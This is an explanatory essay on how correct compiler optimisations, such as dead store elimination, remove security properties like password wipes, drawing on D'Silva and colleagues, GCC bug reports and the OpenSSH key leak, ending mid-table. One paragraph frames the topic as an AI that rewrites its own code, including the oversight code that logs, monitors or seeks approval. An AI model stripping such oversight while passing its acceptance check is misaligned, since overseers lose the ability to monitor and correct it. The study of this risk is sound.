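# Output-preserving optimisations that destroy non-functional safety properties

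## What an optimiser promises to keep

A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program by reordering, merging and deleting parts of it so that it runs faster or takes up less room. They may do so only if the program still does the same job. Much research has gone into ensuring this, and *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, by D'Silva, Payer and Song, puts the work on proving compilers correct at nearly half a century.

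"The same job", though, mostly means the same output. It mostly leaves aside how long the program took, how much power it drew and what data it left in memory, and programmers sometimes depend on those things for security. So an optimiser that follows every rule can remove a protection from a program without making its output incorrect. D'Silva and colleagues named this the correctness-security gap.

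### From source code to machine code

Source code is the text a programmer writes in a language such as C. A compiler first splits this text into words and symbols, builds a tree out of them, and rejects the program if it breaks the language's grammar or type rules. It then turns the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), a form with a small set of instructions that isn't tied to any particular processor and sometimes isn't tied to any particular source language either. Most optimisation happens on the IR, in steps called passes. One pass might find needlessly repeated calculations, and the next might remove them. One change often makes another possible, so a compiler runs many passes in a row. Finally, it translates the IR into machine code, the instructions for one kind of processor, and may optimise a little more at that stage.

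Clang/LLVM, a widely used C compiler, has a front end that produces an intermediate representation (IR), an optimiser that works on the IR, and a back end that produces the machine code (Shivarpatna Venkatesh, Handadi and Mory, 2019, *The Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography*). GCC, the other major free C compiler, uses several IRs.

For a harmless optimisation, take a loop from ANSI's *Rationale for American National Standard for Information Systems*, the commentary that the American standards committee for C published with its draft in the late 1980s:

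```c
for (i = 0; i < N; ++i)
    *ttyport = a[i] & mask1 & mask2;
```

The loop takes each number in the list `a`, uses the bitwise operator `&` to keep only the bits that are also set in both masks, and sends the result to a terminal port. As written, it performs two `&` operations per number, or 2,000 for a list of 1,000. The masks stay the same while the loop runs, so the compiler can work out `mask1 & mask2` once beforehand and reuse the answer, which reduces the count to 1,001. The terminal still receives the same 1,000 values in the same order, so someone reading the screen could not tell which version had run, though someone who timed it precisely enough might.

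### The as-if rule

The C standard defines what a program means using an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out every line as written. That machine would compute `mask1 & mask2` again on each of the 1,000 iterations, but a real one doesn't have to. The ANSI committee explained that compiler writers may use any method that produces the same result as the abstract machine, which is known as the as-if rule. Oracle, in its C compiler documentation, describes the rule as "a general license" to depart from the abstract machine in any way that leaves a valid program's behaviour unchanged.

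Everything then hangs on what counts as behaviour. *Program execution*, the section of the 1999 C standard on this point, sets three minimum requirements:

- Reads and writes of volatile objects (pieces of memory that the programmer has marked with the keyword `volatile`) have to be complete at certain fixed points in the program, and later ones must not have started.
- When the program ends, its files must hold the data that the abstract machine would have written to them.
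- Exchanges with an interactive device, such as a terminal, must run in the proper way, so that a prompt appears before the program waits for the reply.

The 2011 edition calls this the program's observable behaviour. The label is a little loose, since the C++ standard, which uses nearly the same words, lists requirements and then calls them the behaviour, as a GitHub user complained (morinmorin (2019), in *"Observable behavior" is not defined properly*). In practice people know what it means. *Taming the Demons* (Uecker, 2023), a paper for the C committee, summarises it as input, output and volatile accesses. Compiler writers usually add termination, so a program that finishes must not become one that hangs, although C lets a compiler assume that certain loops without visible effects finish.

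The keyword `volatile` is the programmer's main way of putting a memory access on the list. According to GCC's *When is a Volatile Object Accessed?*, its ordinary uses are talking to hardware and passing data between threads, the parts of a program that run side by side. In the loop above, the terminal port is volatile, so the compiler may do less masking but has to perform all 1,000 writes. However, GCC may reorder or combine volatile accesses that fall between two of the fixed points, and Uecker reported that some compilers don't consistently treat volatile accesses as observable, even though the standard requires it.

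The list of what an optimiser must preserve doesn't include running time, so a compiled program may take a microsecond or an hour and still satisfy the rule. The list also omits energy use. D'Silva and colleagues add two more omissions: the amount of memory a program occupies and its use of the stack, the region where each running function keeps its local variables.

An optimiser also doesn't promise to keep the contents of ordinary memory. This is easier to get wrong, because *Program execution* does class a change to an ordinary variable as a side effect. But a compiler may skip an operation if nothing uses its value and it produces no *needed* side effects, and a write to ordinary memory that nothing reads again isn't needed. The ANSI committee had a harmless case in mind, a loop that adds up a list. The compiler can keep the running total in a register, a storage slot inside the processor,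 without updating the memory set aside for the total while the loop runs. But *secure_clear (update to N2599)* (Ojeda, 2020), a proposal to the C and C++ committees, shows a function that overwrites a password with zeros just before it ends. The program never reads those zeros, so the same permission lets the compiler skip the write and leave the password in memory.

*Program execution* allows a compiler to guarantee more than the minimum. It even describes one whose memory would match the abstract machine at every sequence point, which would make `volatile` redundant. Such a compiler would give up much of the speed that people want from an optimiser.

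The rule also protects only valid programs. Some operations, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large for its type, are undefined behaviour, meaning that the standard sets no requirement for them and the compiler may assume they never happen. Sources disagree on how much of a run loses protection when one does. *General principles*, a chapter from a draft of the C++20 standard, removes the guarantee for the entire run, including everything before the undefined operation. Uecker argued that C is better read more narrowly, so that any output due before the undefined operation must still appear.

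### Three ways to check that two programs agree

The usual way to check whether an optimised program still works is to ask whether it is output-equivalent to the original, meaning that both versions return the same outputs for the same inputs. This equivalence may cover all inputs or only the tested ones, and a program that matches the original on every tested input can still differ on many others.

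Testing is the easy method: it runs both versions on a sample of inputs and compares the results. It misses any input outside the sample, and samples are small. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. The inputs that cause trouble don't always look special, either. *Program execution* gives the example of the sum `a + 32760 + b + 5`, which ordinary algebra would let a compiler regroup as `(a + b) + 32765`. Suppose the program runs on a machine whose integers range from −32,768 to 32,767 and which halts with an error on anything outside that range. For a = −32,754 and b = −15, the original computes 6, then −9, then −4, but the regrouped version starts with −32,769 and halts. A tester could try many everyday values of `a` and `b` without finding such a pair.

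Translation validation replaces the sample with a proof about one program at a time. After the optimiser has run, a separate tool compares its input with its output. For LLVM, this tool is *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). It takes a function in IR before and after optimisation and either proves that the change was legitimate or produces inputs on which it goes wrong. A change is legitimate if the new version does only things that the old one permitted, which is called refinement. The tool checks for refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change the meaning of code in ways they are allowed to, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. For example, if two integers overflow when added, the C source permits anything, so the optimised version may return a definite number.

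Loops are the weak point of this method. Alive2 unrolls a loop, writing out its iterations one after another up to some bound, so a check that stops at eight iterations misses an error that first appears in the ninth. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues accepted that limit because the alternative, automatically verifying the source code of LLVM's memory optimisations for every possible input program, was not yet feasible.

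A proof that covers all programs is possible for compilers designed around it. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has such a proof, and a computer has checked every step. Roughly, the theorem is that if the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows. This result is not limited to sampled cases or to a fixed number of loop iterations. It relies on a mathematical description of C and of the processor, and it guarantees nothing where that description differs from the real machine. Tools outside the proof, such as the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into a finished program, can still introduce errors.

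The methods differ widely in how many output errors they miss, but much less in how well they check anything else. A test that compares results accepts a version that takes ten times as long, or one that leaves a password in memory. Adding a timer would mean checking something besides output equivalence. Proofs are more rigorous but have the same limitation. D'Silva and colleagues found that even the most detailed descriptions used in compiler proofs cover the state of the program but not that of the underlying machine, and a proof can't establish facts about something its description leaves out.

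### Functional properties, non-functional properties and "safety"

A program's functional properties concern the result it returns, while its non-functional properties concern how it runs, including its timing, what it leaves in memory and the records it keeps. Two programs that return the same sorted list of names share their functional properties, but if one takes a second and the other an hour, they differ in a non-functional one. C gives programmers no explicit way to state requirements such as erasing a secret after use, as Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues point out, so the code only implies them.

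If a C program writes a log to a file, the log is observable behaviour, and a compiler that dropped it would break the standard. A test that checks only the returned value would not detect the missing log. Output equivalence, in the sense of returning the same value, is therefore a weaker requirement than the as-if rule, and an optimiser that only has to pass such a test may remove things that a C compiler must keep. However, the standard's requirement on files applies to their contents when the program ends, so it does not by itself guarantee that a log entry reached the file before the action it records.

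The word "safety" also has two senses. In program verification, the field that proves facts about programs, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens in a run, and any violation happens at a moment one can point to. "The program never writes past the end of an array" is a safety property in this sense, and so is "the program never prints a wrong total", which few people would call a matter of safety. In the everyday sense, safety covers whatever protects people, data or control over a system, and this is generally what people mean when they worry that an optimiser has destroyed a safety property. Some of these protections, such as "no payment leaves without approval", also meet the technical definition. Others, such as "the program's timing doesn't give away its key", are hyperproperties, which one can judge only by comparing several runs.

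Like a compiler, a self-optimising AI rewrites code, but the code is some of what it runs on, including the program around its model. It does this to make that code faster, cheaper or better. A rewrite must pass a test or proof, called the acceptance check, before it replaces the old code. Oversight code is the part of the system that records, monitors or limits what the system does, or submits its actions to somebody for approval, without contributing to the result.

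## The gap between correct and secure compilation

In 2015, D'Silva and colleagues defined the correctness-security gap, which arises when a compiler optimisation breaks a security guarantee that the programmer built into the source code. They assumed that the optimisation is sound in theory and implemented correctly, which rules out a compiler bug, the usual explanation for an insecure compiled program.

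The simplest example D'Silva and colleagues give is a wipe like the one in Ojeda's password function, with a key in place of the password. Dead store elimination, an optimisation that researchers had already proved correct, deletes the wipe. An auditor who read the source line by line would find nothing wrong. Programmers had complained about such deletions on the GCC and Linux mailing lists for years, and D'Silva and colleagues didn't claim to have discovered them. They wanted to know why proving that two programs do the same job doesn't also prove that they are equally secure.

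Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, distinguishes two ways a compiler can provide security. It can add the protection itself (mitigation), or it can keep an already secure source program secure (preservation). The correctness-security gap is a failure of preservation.

### Equivalence depends on the observer

Before comparing two programs, one has to decide what counts as a difference. D'Silva and colleagues did this with an observation space, a pair of functions written (vis, obs). Both apply to states, where a state is a snapshot of everything in a running program that affects what it does next:

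- vis : States → {true, false} is true if an attacker can see some part of the state.
- obs : States → Obs gives what the attacker sees, if vis is true. Obs is the set of possible observations.

A run of a program is a sequence of states. The attacker's observation of a run is the list produced by removing the invisible states and applying obs to the rest. Program Q observationally subsumes program P if, for every run of P with a non-empty observation, Q has a run with the same observation. Two programs are observationally equivalent if each subsumes the other.

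D'Silva and colleagues illustrated this with two very small programs:

```c
// Program 1
int x = 5;
int y = x + 1;

// Program 2
int x = 3;
int y = x + 3;
```

Both finish with y equal to 6. Whether they are equivalent depends on who is looking:

| What the observer sees | Program 1 | Program 2 | Can the observer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, whether a variable is odd or even | x odd, y even | x odd, y even | No |
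| The same, plus the number of statements executed | x odd, y even; 2 statements | x odd, y even; 2 statements | No |
| All variables, but only at the end | x = 5, y = 6 | x = 3, y = 6 | Yes |
| Only y, and only at the end | y = 6 | y = 6 | No |

Observing more of a run doesn't necessarily reveal more. An observer who sees only whether x is odd or even at every step misses a difference that is visible to one who sees its full value once, at the end. Under the as-if rule, the two programs are interchangeable because neither prints anything, and a compiler could even delete both lines. This would matter only if the value of x mattered to someone who could read the memory.

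A compiler is correct for a given observation space if every program it produces is observationally equivalent to its source program. Ordinary compiler correctness assumes an observer who sees roughly the program's inputs and outputs. Security can use the same definition with an observer who sees more. D'Silva and colleagues noted that the literature usually leaves the choice of observer unstated.

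Equivalence in this sense doesn't make a program secure. If the source leaks a password to an observer, a faithful compiler produces a program that leaks it too.

Barthe points out a further difficulty. Refinement, the weaker relation that Alive2 checks, does not preserve security properties in the form that compiler correctness normally uses. Suppose the source lets a program print either 0 or 1. A compiled version that prints the last bit of a secret key is a valid refinement, because each run prints something the source allowed. But someone who compares runs made with different keys can see that the output depends on the key. Many security properties are hyperproperties, which are defined over sets of runs rather than single runs.

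### The machine that the proofs leave out

Compiler proofs describe a program running on an abstract machine like the one in the C standard, which D'Silva and colleagues call the source machine. Its state consists of the global variables, the stack and the heap (memory that a program requests as it goes along). That is enough to prove that an optimisation preserves the output. Real computers differ from it in ways that attackers use:

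- The source machine keeps code and data apart. A real computer stores both in the same memory, and exploits depend on this.
- An uninitialised variable on the source machine has a special "undefined" value. On a real computer, it has whatever value was already in that register or memory cell.
- When a function returns, its local variables disappear from the source machine. In real memory they stay until something overwrites them.
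- The source machine has no clock or power meter, and the proofs often treat the evaluation of a whole expression as a single step.

To show that these omissions cause the gap, D'Silva and colleagues recast a correctness proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimised program that ends in a visible state. The writer must then find a run of the original that looks the same to the observer. If the writer can always answer, and can still do so when the two programs swap places, the programs are equivalent. They played the game on this function:

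```c
int inc(int a) {
    int x = a + 1;    // nothing reads x
    return a + 1;
}
```

Suppose an optimiser deletes the line that sets x. On the source machine, an observer sees only arguments and return values and can't tell the two versions apart, because both return a + 1. D'Silva and colleagues then considered a machine closer to a real one, on which the observer can also see what a function leaves on the stack. If a is 7, the original leaves a 7 and an 8 on the stack, while the optimised version leaves only the 7. No run of the original matches that second state, so this observer can tell the versions apart.

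The proof technique was the same both times and only the machine model changed, as D'Silva and colleagues noted in their slides. If they are right, catching security losses does not require a new kind of proof. Modelling timing, for instance, requires a machine whose states include a time stamp that the observer can read. However, they only sketched these machines, and conceded that specifying how each statement changes a machine's state would be tedious. A model of timing also needs an execution time for every statement, which on real processors depends on caches and other hardware details.

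The example also shows how strict the test is. The optimised function leaves less data in memory than the original, which is hardly a security problem, but it fails because the test counts any difference. With an observer who sees all leftover memory and exact timing, almost every useful optimisation would fail. A workable version therefore has to specify which data is secret and which timings matter, and the source code usually doesn't include that information.

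### Secrets, checks and side channels

D'Silva and colleagues sorted the losses into three classes. Secrets persist when an optimisation removes the code that erases them, or keeps them in memory longer than the programmer intended. Security checks disappear when the compiler assumes that undefined behaviour never happens and so removes a test for it. Side channels appear when an optimisation makes running time or some other measurable effect depend on a secret.

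*Not So Fast* (2020) proposes a fourth class, which Brown and Pande had suggested a year earlier. Optimisation can increase the number and quality of gadgets, short stretches of a program's own code that an attacker strings together to make the program do something else. This class differs slightly from the others because the programmer wrote no protection for the optimiser to remove. Optimisation only makes the compiled program easier to exploit once an attacker has broken into it.

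### How the gap differs from a compiler bug

A compiler has a bug if the compiled program behaves differently from what the language standard requires. Turning 2 + 2 into 5 would be a bug even in a program with nothing to protect. In the correctness-security gap, the compiler violates no requirement of the language standard, and D'Silva and colleagues say they don't consider compilers buggy for failing to do something they weren't designed to do.

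D'Silva and colleagues compared the gap between correct and secure compilation with an earlier change in hardware. Compiler writers had designed most optimisations for computers on which all threads' memory operations take effect in a single shared order. When processors that relax this order became common, researchers had to check whether the old optimisations were still correct, and some weren't. Compilers then gained new mechanisms, such as barriers that keep memory operations in order. D'Silva and colleagues hoped for a similar re-examination of optimisations for security.

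Later researchers don't all mean the same thing by "compiler-introduced security bugs". *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict definition, close to that of D'Silva and colleagues. A bug qualifies only if the unoptimised program has no security problem on its target machine, optimisation creates the problem, the programmer has not misused any language keyword, and the compiler has not violated the language specification.

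To find such cases, Xu and colleagues searched 9,334 GCC bug reports, 1,443 LLVM bug reports and 998,963 changes to the Linux kernel. The kernel changes were useful because programmers who run into a troublesome optimisation often work around it in their own code and explain why, instead of reporting it to the compiler's developers. The team filtered by keyword and report category to get 4,827 candidates, then spent about 1,500 hours examining them by hand. They confirmed 122 bugs, 68 from the bug trackers and 54 from the kernel, and grouped them into 48 types, of which they could reproduce 34. (The paper's conclusion gives 68 types, but its text and tables give 48.) About half of the bugs could crash a program, a fifth could make the system hang, another fifth could leak information, and the rest let an attacker bypass a security check.

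Xu and colleagues traced the bugs to two causes:

- In 95 of the 122, the compiler relied on an assumption that conflicted with what the programmer was doing. The most common one is that the program has no undefined behaviour, but there are others. In one case, a program tested whether a divisor was zero and, if so, called an error function that never returns. GCC assumed that the function would return, as most do, and on one type of processor it moved the division ahead of the test. The program then crashed on the very input that the programmer had guarded against.
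- In the other 27, the property lay outside the language specification altogether. Sensitive data stayed in memory too long or reached the wrong place in 21 of these, and 5 involved timing. The last one involved speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them.

The three classes described by D'Silva and colleagues cover at most an estimated 69% of the 122 bugs. The gap between correct and secure compilation is therefore wider than the original examples suggested, although the 69% figure depends on how one defines the classes.

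A broader definition comes from Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CISB-Bench*, a dataset of short C programs taken from GCC and LLVM bug reports. A program counts as a compiler-introduced security bug if it meets three conditions:

- Compiler causation: something the compiler did, such as an optimisation or a step in producing machine code, caused the failure or materially enabled it.
- Semantic or protection change: the compiler's action changed how the program behaves, or changed a run-time protection that the programmer had requested.
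- Security relevance: the change affects something that security depends on, such as memory safety or confidentiality.

None of these requires the compiler to have followed the standard, so an ordinary miscompilation counts if it has a security effect. In one case, a programmer used a Clang option that adds bounds checks, which detect attempts to read past the end of an array. Clang caught a bad access when the program read the array element directly, but not when the program first took the element's address and read from that. The compiler left out a protection it was supposed to add, so this is a failure of mitigation in Barthe's terms and not an example of the correctness-security gap.

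Pradhan and colleagues retrieved 35,711 reports, of which 2,036 came with a complete C program that they could compile at four optimisation levels. They ran a keyword search and a language model over these reports and kept the 429 programs that both had flagged. Two undergraduates who had taken compiler courses then judged all 429 independently and agreed on 369 (86.0%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.662, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 52 of the 60 disagreements, the same reviewer saw a security bug and the other didn't. A doctoral researcher settled the disputed cases, which left 280 compiler-introduced security bugs and 149 programs that didn't qualify.

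Only 8 of the 280 mainly concern the handling of sensitive data, which would include a deleted password wipe. Memory safety is the largest category, with 44. The dataset doesn't measure prevalence, as Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge, so the low count doesn't mean that lost secrets are rare. Their selection left out any report without a self-contained program. The 429 also come from only 283 separate reports, so some are closely related.

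Where researchers look for cases probably also affects what they find. Xu and colleagues found that 2 of the 68 bugs from bug trackers involved properties outside the language specification, compared with 25 of the 54 from the Linux kernel. They suspect that programmers don't report such cases because they know compiler developers won't treat them as bugs. *CISB-Bench* draws only on bug trackers, so it may undercount these cases for the same reason. The kernel figures are also biased, because a kernel handles more sensitive data than most programs and the team searched its history for words such as "security" and "attack". We can't estimate from either study how often compilers cause these problems in software generally.

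Some newer work uses the term "compiler-introduced security bug" differently. In *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, Oh and Kim (2026) randomly altered the IR of 34 test programs and compared optimised with unoptimised versions. They reported 23 new bugs in LLVM 18. Their tool flags a case when the two versions produce different outputs or the optimised one crashes. It can catch a deleted overflow check if the input causes an overflow, but it can't detect a password left in memory or a change in timing, because the outputs still match.

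### Who is at fault

Compiler and security developers have argued for more than twenty years over who should prevent these losses. Much of the argument took place in GCC's public bug tracker, and it was often rude.

*Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security* (wagnerjd, 2002) is a bug report about GCC deleting a call to `memset`, the C function that fills a block of memory with a chosen value. The programmer who filed it had used the call to overwrite a password. GCC's documentation said that a compiler has a bug if the code it produces doesn't correctly execute the source, so he thought the deletion was a bug. Florian Weimer closed the report within a week. He replied that "correctly" meant according to the C standard and GCC's documentation, and that the standard allowed the deletion because clearing the password had no externally visible effect.

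wagnerjd then proposed that GCC should never delete a `memset` that writes zeros. Weimer's answer is probably the best technical argument on the compiler developers' side. The exception would deal with only one form of the problem, he said, because a programmer had no way to tell the compiler that some data was critical and that it must not make copies. Anyone who really needed the data gone would have to inspect the machine code anyway. One could add that compilers delete a great many useless writes, and the few that protect a secret look just like the rest.

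The other famous quarrel began when felix-gcc (2007) reported, in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, that GCC had removed a check for integer overflow. The check added 100 to a number and tested whether the result was larger than the original. Overflow of a signed integer is undefined behaviour, so GCC assumed that it never happened. GCC developer Drea Pinski replied that a programmer can test before the addition, by checking whether the number is greater than the largest possible integer minus 100. That version is valid C, and the compiler has to keep it. Programmers with old code could also use `-fwrapv`, an option that makes overflowing integers wrap around to negative numbers. Pinski argued that making this option the default would penalise people who had written their checks properly, because it would slow everyone's code somewhat.

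This is a strong case, because a standard can't let people write a program once and compile it with different compilers if each compiler's developers also have to guess at requirements it doesn't state. The rule on overflow wasn't new either, as Pinski traced GCC's behaviour back to at least 1994.

felix-gcc replied that compiler developers owe their users more than conformity to a document. A great deal of existing software relied on the old check, and another participant asked who was going to go through millions of lines of code to replace it. The recommended version also requires the programmer to know the largest value of the type in question, and C doesn't provide a constant for every type. In his view, a compiler should make a risky optimisation something that users switch on, as GCC had done with some others.

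He also doubted that the optimisation saved any time. In his own test, multiplying two large numbers took 1,414 processor cycles with or without `-fwrapv`. Pinski answered that the test used code that didn't benefit, and ian (2007), in the same thread, said that others had shown a slowdown on SPEC, a standard set of speed tests. Xu and colleagues later tested a group of options that restrict assumptions about undefined behaviour. They slowed SPEC programs by 17.7% with GCC and 7.2% with Clang, and stopped or caught only slightly more than half of the relevant bugs. So the optimisation does speed up some programs, though those figures cover many options besides `-fwrapv`.

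Security developers also object that the deletion is silent. In *GCC bug 30475*, on the Cryptography mailing list, a contributor argued that if undefined behaviour is a bug, the compiler should reject the program instead of accepting it and removing the check. Taken literally, this won't work, because almost any addition could overflow on some input and the compiler can't know which inputs will arrive. It is more realistic for the compiler to warn whenever it deletes a check because of undefined behaviour, and compilers already do this in some cases.

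Expecting programmers to know all the rules also seems unrealistic. C has more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C, and found that 90.3% knew what undefined behaviour was but only 48.4% knew that compilers assume it never happens. The respondents, only six of whom came from compiler developer communities, leaned slightly towards holding the compiler responsible. On a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's responsibility) to 9 (entirely the compiler's), their average scores were 5.81 for bugs that involve undefined behaviour and 5.87 for properties outside the specification.

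The two kinds of case deserve different answers, though their survey scores are almost the same. The programmer whose overflow check disappeared had broken a rule of C and could have used a valid, if clumsy, check. The programmer who overwrote a password had written valid C that expressed what he wanted, and Weimer conceded that the language had no way to mark the data as critical. The workaround in the bug report, reading the password back through a `volatile` pointer after clearing it, amounts to tricking the compiler. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) describes years of such tricks by security engineers, none of them reliable.

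Advice to programmers still mostly puts the burden on them. In its C guidelines, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute warns that compilers may remove code added for security, and tells programmers to make sure operations on sensitive data run as intended. Others want to change the tools. In a 2014 message in the GCC mailing list thread *Optimising away memset() calls?*, Sandy Harris wanted `memset` itself to clear memory reliably, so nobody would have to learn about a special function. Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues argued that compilers should take developers' intentions into account and that working groups should press for security requirements in the standards.

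The C committee has since partly addressed the problem. As a 2024 comment on the original 2002 report notes, the 2011 standard introduced `memset_s` and the 2023 standard `memset_explicit`, which compilers may not optimise away, so a programmer can now require in standard C that a particular block of memory be cleared. Standard C still has no way to forbid other copies of the data, as Weimer noted in 2002, or to require that a function take the same time whatever the key.

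## Wiping secrets from memory

A program that handles a password or key usually overwrites it after the last use, because data left in memory may be copied elsewhere. In a 2002 bug report, wagnerjd listed the swap file (disk space to which an operating system moves data when memory runs short), temporary files and memory dumps as places it could end up. A bug in the program can also send the leftover data to an attacker.

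### How the wipe disappears

Quarkslab, a security company, followed one deletion through Clang/LLVM. Its example, slightly shortened, is this function:

```c
void get_password(void) {
    char pwd[64];
    if (read_password(pwd, sizeof pwd))
        process(pwd, sizeof pwd);
    memset(pwd, 0, sizeof pwd);
}
```

The array `pwd` takes up 64 bytes of the stack. `read_password` fills it, `process` uses it, and `memset` overwrites it with zeros before the function returns.

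Compilers find useless writes by liveness analysis. A variable is live at some point in a program if a path onward from that point reads its value before overwriting it. The compiler starts at the end of the function and works backwards, applying one rule to each statement s:

live before s = what s reads ∪ (live after s − what s overwrites)

If several statements could come next, as at an `if`, a variable is live when it is live before any of them. At the return no local variable is live, because C ends their lifetimes there. For `pwd`, the analysis goes as follows:

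| Statement, last one first | What it does with `pwd` | Live after it? | Live before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | Nothing | No | No |
| `memset` | Overwrites all of it | No | No |
| `process` | Reads it | No | Yes |
| `read_password` | May read or write it | Yes | Yes |

The `memset` is a dead store, meaning a write to a variable that isn't live afterwards. A compiler normally can't delete a call to a function whose effects are unknown, but Clang recognises `memset` and translates it into a special IR operation whose exact effect is built into the optimiser. When Quarkslab ran only the dead store elimination pass, that operation disappeared and the rest of the function's code didn't change. When they made the function return `pwd[0]` after the wipe, so that one of the zeros was read, the `memset` remained. D’Silva and colleagues point out that a compiler may also remove a loop that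 writes the zeros.

The deletion is correct because no valid C program can detect it. `read_password` might have kept the address of `pwd`, but using that address after `get_password` returns is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume it never happens.

The password is still there, though, because returning from a function only moves the marker for the end of the stack. The 64 bytes keep their contents until a later call overwrites them. Suppose a later function reserves the same 64 bytes for a network message, fills in the first 10 and mistakenly sends all 64. The other 54 bytes are probably zeros if the wipe ran, but they may hold most of the password if the compiler deleted it. Sending them is a bug either way, and the programmer wrote the wipe to limit the damage from such bugs.

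### From Bugtraq to OpenSSH

On 5 November 2002, Michael Howard warned readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security holes, that a `memset` in his source code was missing from the compiled program. He attributed this to "dead store removal", which he described as common in modern C and C++ compilers. Tedesco (2002) replied in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* that he had tried GCC 2.96 and it kept the call. He wondered whether an optimiser should remove function calls at all, since a function might write to a file. He guessed, correctly, that compilers treat well-known functions such as `memset` differently. Six days after Howard's post, wagnerjd reported the same deletion in GCC 3.2.

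Whether a wipe survived therefore depended on the compiler and its version, and upgrading the compiler could remove a wipe that had worked for years. The OpenSSH client, a program for logging in to remote computers, had wipes that a compiler could remove. In January 2016 the security company Qualys disclosed a vulnerability in the client, CVE-2016-0777, that let a malicious server steal users' private keys.

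According to Qualys' *Roaming through the OpenSSH client* (2016), the client had contained an undocumented feature for resuming broken connections since 2010. The feature kept recently sent data in a buffer so that the client could resend it. A malicious server could choose the buffer's size and make the client send the whole buffer before the client had written anything to it. The server then received whatever the program had previously stored in that memory.

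Qualys at first thought that private keys were safe, because OpenSSH wiped both the keys and its temporary copies before releasing their memory. In experiments, however, they recovered keys partially or completely, and they found three reasons:

- The C library's file-reading functions keep their own buffers, and on BSD systems the library released these without wiping them.
- OpenSSH read a key into a buffer that grew as necessary. Growing it could move the contents to a new place and leave a partial copy in the old one. In versions from 6.7 onward, the file for an ordinary 2048-bit RSA key was long enough for this to happen.
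- Most versions wiped the temporary copies with `memset` or the similar `bzero`. Older versions of GCC kept these calls, but GCC 5 and Clang removed them.

Qualys ranked the deleted wipes as the least severe of the three problems and the file-reading buffers as the most severe, though researchers often cite the case as an example of harm from dead store elimination. Some users' keys would still have been exposed if the compiler had kept every store.

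### Four families of countermeasure

By then programmers had invented many ways to stop compilers from deleting wipes. In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) collected these techniques from open-source security projects and tested them with GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. They called a technique effective if it was guaranteed to work, effective in practice if it had no guarantee but worked in every test, and flawed if it failed in at least one configuration. They divided the techniques into four families.

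**Platform functions.** The easiest method is to call a wiping function that the operating system or C library provides. Windows has `SecureZeroMemory`, which Microsoft's compiler never removes. OpenBSD and FreeBSD have `explicit_bzero`. `memset_s`, from the 2011 C standard, would also work, but it belongs to an optional annex that a library must implement completely or not at all, and Yang and colleagues found no mainstream library that implemented the annex. `memset_s` also takes two sizes, the length of the buffer and the number of bytes to write, and a programmer who sets either to zero by mistake wipes nothing.

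Turning off all optimisation keeps every wipe but can make a program much slower. GCC and Clang have an option, `-fno-builtin-memset`, that is supposed to stop them from substituting their own version of `memset`. Yang and colleagues rated it as flawed because, under a common Linux setting that adds bounds checks, the system's header file calls the compiler's version directly, and the optimiser can then delete the wipe.

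**Hiding the meaning of the write.** If the compiler can't tell that a function only clears memory, it can't delete the call. The simplest way to arrange this is to put the wiping function in a separate source file, because compilers normally translate one file at a time. Another is weak linkage, which OpenBSD's `explicit_bzero` uses. With shorter names, it works like this:

```c
__attribute__((weak)) void hook(void *p, size_t n) { }

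void explicit_bzero(void *p, size_t n) {
    memset(p, 0, n);
    hook(p, n);
}
```

The hook does nothing, but because it is declared `weak`, another file can replace it at link time. A replacement could read the buffer, so a compiler working on this file alone must keep the writes that zero it.

Link-time optimisation defeats both tricks because it lets the optimiser work on all the files together. By then the linker can determine which version of the hook the program will use. If it is the empty one, the optimiser can drop the call, copy the rest of `explicit_bzero` into the function that called it, and delete the remaining `memset` because nothing reads the memory it clears. OpenBSD and FreeBSD avoid this because their programs load the C library when they start, so the optimiser never processes the library's code and the program's code together.

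A third trick is to call `memset` through a volatile function pointer. The compiler must read the pointer again each time and can't assume that it still points to `memset`. This worked on all three compilers, though the standard allows a compiler to add a check for whether the pointer points to `memset` and delete the wipe if it does. Yang and colleagues knew of no compiler that did this and thought it unlikely. Writing the function in assembly language also prevents the compiler from recognising what it does, as long as nothing optimises the assembly code, but it requires a version for each type of processor.

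Some methods force the compiler to keep the write even though it can see what the code does. Many projects write the zeros through a pointer to volatile data. This worked in every test, although the standard lets each compiler decide whether such a write to an ordinary buffer counts as a volatile access. Early versions of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, filled the buffer with values calculated from a global counter so that the compiler couldn't easily tell that the writes were pointless. This was effective but notoriously slow, and OpenSSL later dropped it.

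The last technique in this family is a memory barrier, which is empty assembly code that the programmer tells the compiler may read memory. The barrier adds no instructions. Later work on opaque observations used a similar idea. But Clang could delete a `memset` placed before the simplest form of the barrier. The Linux kernel's version worked more reliably because it also passes the buffer's address to the assembly code.

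Small details can make these tricks fail. In an online discussion of the OpenSSH hole, nybble41 (2016, *Unsecure optimization?*) tried declaring the buffer itself volatile and passing it to `memset`. The compiler issued a warning but still deleted the call, because `memset` takes an ordinary pointer. nybble41 suggested a different barrier, and another participant replied that it failed to compile for an array in GCC 4.5 to 4.7.

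### Eleven security projects

Yang and colleagues then checked how well eleven well-known security projects wiped their secrets, using the latest stable versions as of 9 October 2016. They modified Clang 3.9 to report each time it deleted a write to memory that stored a constant the program never used again. They went through the reports by hand to see which of the deleted writes were wipes and whether the data was sensitive.

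| Project | Wipes deleted | Of sensitive data | Verdict | Reason |
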